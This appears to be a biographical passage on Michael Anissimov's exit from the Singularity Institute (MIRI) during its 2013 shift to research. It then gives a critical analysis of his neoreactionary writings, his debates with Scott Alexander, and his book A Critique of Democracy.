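The Institute was already under some pressure to do more research. In his 2011 interview, Karnofsky had observed that many impressive people spoke at the Summit but few endorsed the Institute's mission or its ability to carry it out. He wanted evidence that the Institute's people were unusually capable, such as patents, technical publications or commercially useful inventions, and more press coverage would not have satisfied him. The staff answered that they were trying to publish in academic journals and thought his scepticism reasonable for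 an outsider.

Even so, in July 2012 the Institute planned to do both kinds of work. It announced in its newsletter that it would spin off its training in rational thinking as the Center for Applied Rationality, so that it could concentrate on "Singularity research and outreach". By December, it no longer treated outreach as a focus alongside research.

Singularity University announced on 6 December 2012 that it had bought the Summit, the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org. The Institute agreed to find a new name and would remain a co-producer of the Summit in some later years. In the announcement, Muehlhauser said that the money would help expand technical research and that he was looking for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. Most of the money went into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team, not into daily operations.

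In the newsletter of 19 December, Muehlhauser told supporters that the Singularity Institute had spent its first twelve years largely on movement-building, through the Summit, the discussion site Less Wrong and other programmes. Under the slogan "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research," he argued that this work had produced enough supporters and potential researchers for the Institute to spend a much larger share of its funds on research.

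The Institute took its new name on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that the sale had obliged it to change its name to prevent confusion with Singularity University. It chose a general name after researchers said they would feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". MIRI also described a "singular focus on research", now that it had handed over the Summit and the training programme.

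On 28 February, MIRI opened a new website at intelligence.org, replacing a site that Anissimov had worked on and that was less than a year old. According to MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013), the new design reflected the shift from movement-building to technical research and put the research and research advisers on the front page. In April, according to Timelines, Muehlhauser published a strategy with less public outreach and more mathematical research on Friendly AI.

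### Leaving the Institute

Anissimov left in January 2013. The Institute announced this in its 7 March newsletter, and Muehlhauser attributed his departure to the sale of the Summit and "some major changes to MIRI's public communications strategy". Muehlhauser did not say whether the Institute had abolished the job or Anissimov had chosen to go.

Muehlhauser did not explain how those changes affected the job, but they probably left much less for a media director to do. The Summit had been the Institute's main attraction for journalists, and another organisation now owned it. An institute that wants to hire a few mathematicians can reach them more easily through papers and workshops than through *GQ* or *Playboy*. The new website also had a press kit, so some communications work remained, but perhaps not enough for a separate post.

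Other departures were also linked to changes at the Institute. Willey left at the end of 2012, which Muehlhauser attributed to the sale of the Summit and her move to Michigan. Ioven Fables, whom the Institute had hired in the summer of 2012 to help with operations, left in April 2013 because its needs had changed when it became a research organisation.

The exact day Anissimov left is unknown. The newsletter of 19 December still called him media director when it publicised his replies to Kelly and Myers. The January newsletter went out before a fundraising deadline on the 20th and does not mention that he was leaving, which might suggest that he left late in the month. That is weak evidence, because Muehlhauser thanked Vassar in the same newsletter and admitted that the thanks were more than a year late.

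In his farewell note, Muehlhauser credited Anissimov with work beyond his job title. He wrote that Anissimov had played a major part in introducing him to the Institute, teaching him its community's history and culture, and had worked hard in 2012 to make the organisation more effective. Anissimov continued to support MIRI's mission and to volunteer for it. A farewell note might not mention a quarrel, but his continued volunteering suggests that they parted on good terms. Muehlhauser did not mention Anissimov's politics.

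## Later writing on politics and technology

Within nine months of leaving the Institute in January 2013, Anissimov was one of the best-known writers in neoreaction, an online movement that rejects democracy and equality. That October the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013), a long rebuttal of the movement. He chose to argue with Anissimov and the movement's founder, Curtis Yarvin, a software engineer who wrote as Mencius Moldbug. Alexander found Anissimov unusually willing to state reactionary theories plainly and give his evidence.

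According to Alexander, neoreactionaries wanted to return to older forms of government and society, especially monarchy and an ethno-nationalist state. They opposed democracy, human rights, multiculturalism and secularism. Yarvin usually wanted to run the state like a corporation, while Anissimov leaned towards feudal monarchy. Some of the movement's ideas came from libertarians who had lost faith in elections. The philosopher Nick Land's essay *The Dark Enlightenment*, which gave neoreaction its other name, calls an April 2009 discussion among libertarians a milestone. In that discussion, Thiel said he no longer thought freedom and democracy were compatible.

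Anissimov wrote for More Right, a group blog whose name was a pun on Less Wrong. According to its introduction, the blog grew out of correspondence in late 2012 among people who had started with the psychology of human error and ended up reading nineteenth-century opponents of democracy. Anissimov was still media director then, but it is unclear whether he took part. The blog was running by October 2013, when Alexander named him as one of its writers. It probably opened after he left the Institute, but its launch date is uncertain. His posts included a two-part FAQ on monarchy and pieces on what Arthur Schopenhauer and the Italian traditionalist Julius Evola thought of it.

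In *Failure Modes of Monarchy* (2013), the neoreactionary blog Anomaly UK complained that outsiders had discovered neoreaction through Anissimov, by way of Alexander, and so overrated the importance of monarchism to it. The complaint is more credible because Anomaly UK itself published serious proposals for monarchy.

### The exchange with Scott Alexander

Anissimov had written that modern society was in severe decline, citing crime, suicide, debt, falling civic participation, falling happiness and rising "time preference", the tendency to put the present before the future. *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* examines each claim. American suicide rates fell by about 20% between 1960 and 2002, and British rates peaked in 1905. Anissimov's graph of government debt had not allowed for inflation or economic growth. He corrected it when Alexander pointed this out, and the new version showed debt falling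 from the Second World War until the 1980s. His source on time preference compared countries, not periods.

Foseti, another neoreactionary blogger, replied that he had never seen any reactionary argue that everything was getting worse. The blog Isegoria quoted him approvingly in a post also called *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013). His reply is a better defense of other neoreactionaries than of Anissimov, who had listed the declines himself. Alexander later accepted that he had been wrong to treat Anissimov's views as those of the whole movement.

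They also disagreed about violence. Neoreactionaries use "demotist" for any government that claims to rule in the name of the people, which puts Stalin and Hitler in the same class as American presidents. Anissimov argued that bad kings were far less dangerous than demotist dictators and "very rarely, if ever" murdered their own people on a large scale. Alexander objected that using this category was like inventing a word for grey animals with large ears, observing that elephants are enormous, and concluding that mice are bigger than grizzly bears. He also listed massacres by monarchs. William the Conqueror killed about 100,000 people in northern England in 1069 and 1070, perhaps 5% of the English population, and the French crown's crusade against the Albigensian heretics may have killed up to a million.

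These cases refute "very rarely, if ever", but they do not establish Alexander's hypothesis that absolutist regimes have always had worse records than progressive ones, because he did not count the monarchies that massacred nobody.

In forum comments that seem to be his, Anissimov made a similar complaint, accusing Alexander of cherry-picking. He said he was working on a broader historical comparison of the stability of monarchies and democracies, linked to one instalment of a reply, and recommended *Democracy: The God That Failed*, a book by the libertarian economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe. A reader answered that the instalment relied heavily on deciding who was a demotist and skipped what Alexander had said about the British monarchy. Alexander later remembered "a couple of brief rebuttals" to his FAQ, some brief replies of his own, and then silence. He partly blamed himself for the silence,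 because he had been trying to stop his comment threads from becoming too hostile.

In *Blogging The Anissimov* (2014), a report on a video debate between Anissimov and the economist Noah Smith, Alexander mentioned that Anissimov's Facebook posts on rising crime had "mostly changed my opinion on the matter". He did not say which figures had persuaded him. A month later he added a note to the FAQ calling its opening section, on social decline, weaker than it should be.

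Alexander thought Anissimov made milder claims than usual in the debate. Anissimov admitted that a return to kings and aristocrats might not work, and said that even the society of fifty years earlier had seemed more stable and connected. Later he said his main reason for promoting monarchy was the "organic state", a country united in a common purpose. He saw America as merely a place where people lived next to each other. When Smith said that liberal societies had in practice been more stable and successful, Anissimov answered that theory was a better guide here than empirical evidence. Alexander wrote that this kind of claim always alarmed him. Anissimov's answer is also hard to reconcile with the book he published the following year, which cites many statistics.

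### A Critique of Democracy

Anissimov gave the fullest statement of his politics in *A Critique of Democracy* (2015), a guide of under 130 pages for neoreactionaries, published by Zenit Books in Berkeley. He no longer argued that nearly everything was getting worse. On the first page, he granted that countries were growing richer and that the world was, on average, becoming less violent, and he deliberately left out crime. He now claimed that science and technology had produced most of this progress in spite of democracy.

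Anissimov began his case with leadership, using a simple game borrowed from the evolutionary psychologist Mark van Vugt. Two individuals need to find food but want to stay together for safety. Two patches offer equally good food, so when one individual sets off for a patch, the other does best to follow. If the same one always gets hungry first, that one becomes the permanent leader. Anissimov then turned to early cities, whose thousands of inhabitants could not all know one another, and to the warrior aristocracies of prehistoric Europe.

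The game explains why groups have leaders, but democracies have them too. It leaves out the hard part of politics, since both players want the same thing and neither loses by following. Anissimov also reported van Vugt's finding that extraverted, talkative people tend to become leaders, which fits elections better than hereditary succession.

Anissimov next argued that democracy divides people. He cited political scientist Robert Putnam's *Bowling Alone*, which describes a collapse in American club membership and other civic life since the 1950s. In 1960, 5% of Americans said they would be displeased if their child married a supporter of another party. By 2010, about 40% said they would be upset. Over roughly a century, government spending had risen from 7% of the economy to 38%. Anissimov argued that each election therefore decides more about people's incomes, so voters fight harder over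 the budget, and each party makes promises that its successors cannot take back.

As Alexander had already pointed out, Putnam himself put much of the blame on technologies such as television. Later in the book, Anissimov offers America in 1955 as an example of a harmonious, high-trust society, even though it was a democracy. He thought the country had become more democratic since the 1960s, which helps his case a little, but television spread over the same decades, and he doesn't try to separate their effects.

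The central chapter, on incentives, summarises Hoppe's argument that a king owns his country's future revenue and can leave it to his children, whereas a president controls it only while in office. Suppose a tax would raise an extra 50 this year but cost the treasury 5 in every later year. A king who discounts future income at 5% a year would refuse, because he values that loss at 5 / 0.05 = 100. A president with three years left after this one would accept, because he loses at most 15.

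This works only if the king expects to keep his throne. If he has a 10% chance each year of losing it for good, each later year's loss counts for only 0.9 / 1.05 as much as the year before. The total is then 30, so he should take the money too. Alexander had argued that real monarchs were seldom secure. Only about thirty of eighty-four Roman emperors died of anything like natural causes, and Elizabeth I came to the throne after decades of revolts, executions and imprisonment in the Tower of London.

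King Leopold of Belgium is an even better test of Hoppe's theory because he ruled in two ways at once. He was a constitutional monarch in mostly democratic Belgium, which Alexander called relatively pleasant and stable, but he ruled the Congo Free State directly, and between two and fifteen million people died there. According to Hoppe's theory, he should have looked after the colony better than elected politicians looked after Belgium.

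Anissimov conceded that a president might happen to care about the distant future. He also accepted that North Korea is a private government in his sense, and blamed its condition on the communism of its founders. But if the rulers' ideology matters that much, ownership alone does not reliably produce good government.

### Testing the argument from growth

Anissimov then asked whether democracy at least makes countries richer, and answered "a straight no". His main evidence was a 1996 paper by the German sociologist Erich Weede. Earlier research had found no robust difference in average growth between democracies and autocracies. Weede's data for 1960 to 1987 gave some evidence that growth rates varied more among autocracies.

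This is a problem for the chapter on incentives, because if owners look after countries better than politicians do, autocracies should grow faster on average. Anissimov could reply that most of those autocrats were generals and party bosses, not hereditary kings, but then the figures provide very little evidence about monarchy. It would be inconsistent for neoreactionaries to classify such regimes as demotist when counting their killings but cite their growth as evidence for private government.

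In his last chapter, Anissimov argued that the greater variance favoured private government. He wrote that democracy "ensures mediocrity" and extended the finding from growth to technology and culture without citing any data. Smith had objected during their debate that high variance often means something has gone wrong. Alexander compared it to the health of hospital patients, which varies more than other people's although none of the patients is unusually healthy.

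That comparison is a little unfair to Anissimov, since some autocracies have grown very fast. Suppose two democracies each grow by 2% a year for 27 years, the span of Weede's data, while one autocracy grows by 5% and another shrinks by 1%, so that the average growth rate is the same. The democracies end up 1.7 times as rich as they began, while the autocracies end up at 3.7 and 0.76 times, an average of about 2.2, because fast growth compounds. Autocracy would be the better choice for someone who cared only about average income, but each person lives in only one of these countries, and people in the second autocracy end up about a quarter poorer and cannot vote out the ruler responsible.

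Anissimov opposed serfdom because people who were free to move could leave aristocrats who treated them badly, and he counted on this to punish such aristocrats. But he also thought states were entitled to keep foreigners out, and people can escape a bad ruler only if another country lets them in.

He added a theory that a nation's wealth depends on the share of its people with an IQ above about 108, and cited a correlation of 0.73 between average national IQ and GDP. The correlation does not show whether higher IQ makes countries richer or the reverse, since richer countries can also feed and school their children better.

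### What he wanted instead

Anissimov rejected fascism as socialist and totalitarian. He thought floating cities were too expensive to matter, and complained that supporters of Yarvin's corporate state rarely explained how anyone would exercise power in it. He preferred a monarchy with a smaller but stronger government, which could start by cutting the state in half, abolishing government health care and scaling back public education. The monarchy would abolish inheritance taxes, and the king would create titled families, exempt them from land tax and expect them to keep a share of their wealth in the country.

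He wanted this state to favour particular ethnic and cultural groups. He wrote that the United States was associated more with white Anglo-Saxon Protestants than with Indians, and that it had the right to limit or stop Indian immigration. He also wanted leaders to promote marriage and traditional social institutions, mainly by example.

To support the promise of small government, Anissimov estimated that historical monarchies had spent 2 to 5% of GDP. Judging by his other figures, this probably had more to do with the period than with monarchy. The United States spent only 7% in 1900, while Bhutan, an absolute monarchy until 2008, spent about 30%. He explained away Bhutan's spending by saying that it had copied the Western state.

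He imagined three ways private government might return to the West. An Orthodox country such as Russia or Romania could restore its monarchy, self-sufficient city-states could form inside weakening countries, or the United States could break apart. As an example of the last, he described "Mormonia", a state in Utah under the president of the Mormon Church. He expected its people to be happier under the church's president than under the American one, and thought little else would change. Mormons already accept the church president's religious authority, so the example gives little idea of how a king would win obedience from people who don't accept his. Anissimov wrote that private government was no panacea and that he mainly wanted people to consider alternatives.

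### Neoreaction and LessWrong

Anissimov's career is one of the main pieces of evidence in a dispute over whether neoreaction grew out of LessWrong. RationalWiki, a website hostile to both, argues in *Neoreactionary movement* that the subculture began among technology-minded libertarians in the San Francisco Bay Area, particularly transhumanists. It points out that Yarvin commented at length on Overcoming Bias, the blog from which LessWrong developed, and that Anissimov worked for the institute that ran LessWrong. It adds that for a long time LessWrong was almost the only place where readers were likely to encounter neoreactionary ideas.

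There was some overlap beyond More Right's name. Anissimov devoted a chapter of his book to cognitive biases, a favourite LessWrong subject, and argued that voters' errors reinforce one another instead of cancelling out. In the same chapter he discussed "futarchy", a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson of Overcoming Bias that people should vote on values and let betting markets settle questions of fact. Some LessWrong users welcomed More Right when it opened because they hoped it would draw arguments about race and similar subjects away from their own site.

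Survey results support the view that the link between LessWrong and neoreaction is exaggerated. In one early survey about 3% of LessWrong users called themselves neoreactionary, and in 2016 only 28 of 3,060 respondents (0.9%) did. Yudkowsky, the site's founder, strongly rejected the movement, and Alexander, one of its best-known writers, argued against it at length. A small group can still be conspicuous in the comments, and the surveys do not count people who picked up the ideas there and left. LessWrong probably did help some neoreactionaries find one another, but very few of its users joined them. Anissimov's former job is weak evidence of a link, since none of his work for the Institute is known to have promoted neoreactionary politics.

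### Artificial intelligence after 2013

Anissimov continued to volunteer for MIRI. A video interview titled "Michael Anissimov – Artificial Intelligence – Progress Towards Safe AI" seems to date from after he left, but the only evidence is a garbled copy of its description, which doesn't establish the date or what he argued.

Anissimov's *A Critique of Democracy* does not discuss AI, although he had called it the biggest threat to humanity four years earlier. He wrote in the book that economies leap forward when civilisations "stumble upon the right technological innovations", and that political history moves in cycles of about 300 years, from benevolent authoritarian rule through democracy, anarchy and tyranny and back again. The arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, the subject of his 2003 talk at Yale, would interrupt any such cycle. There is too little record of his views after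 2015 to tell whether he had changed his mind or simply kept the subject out of a short book about government.
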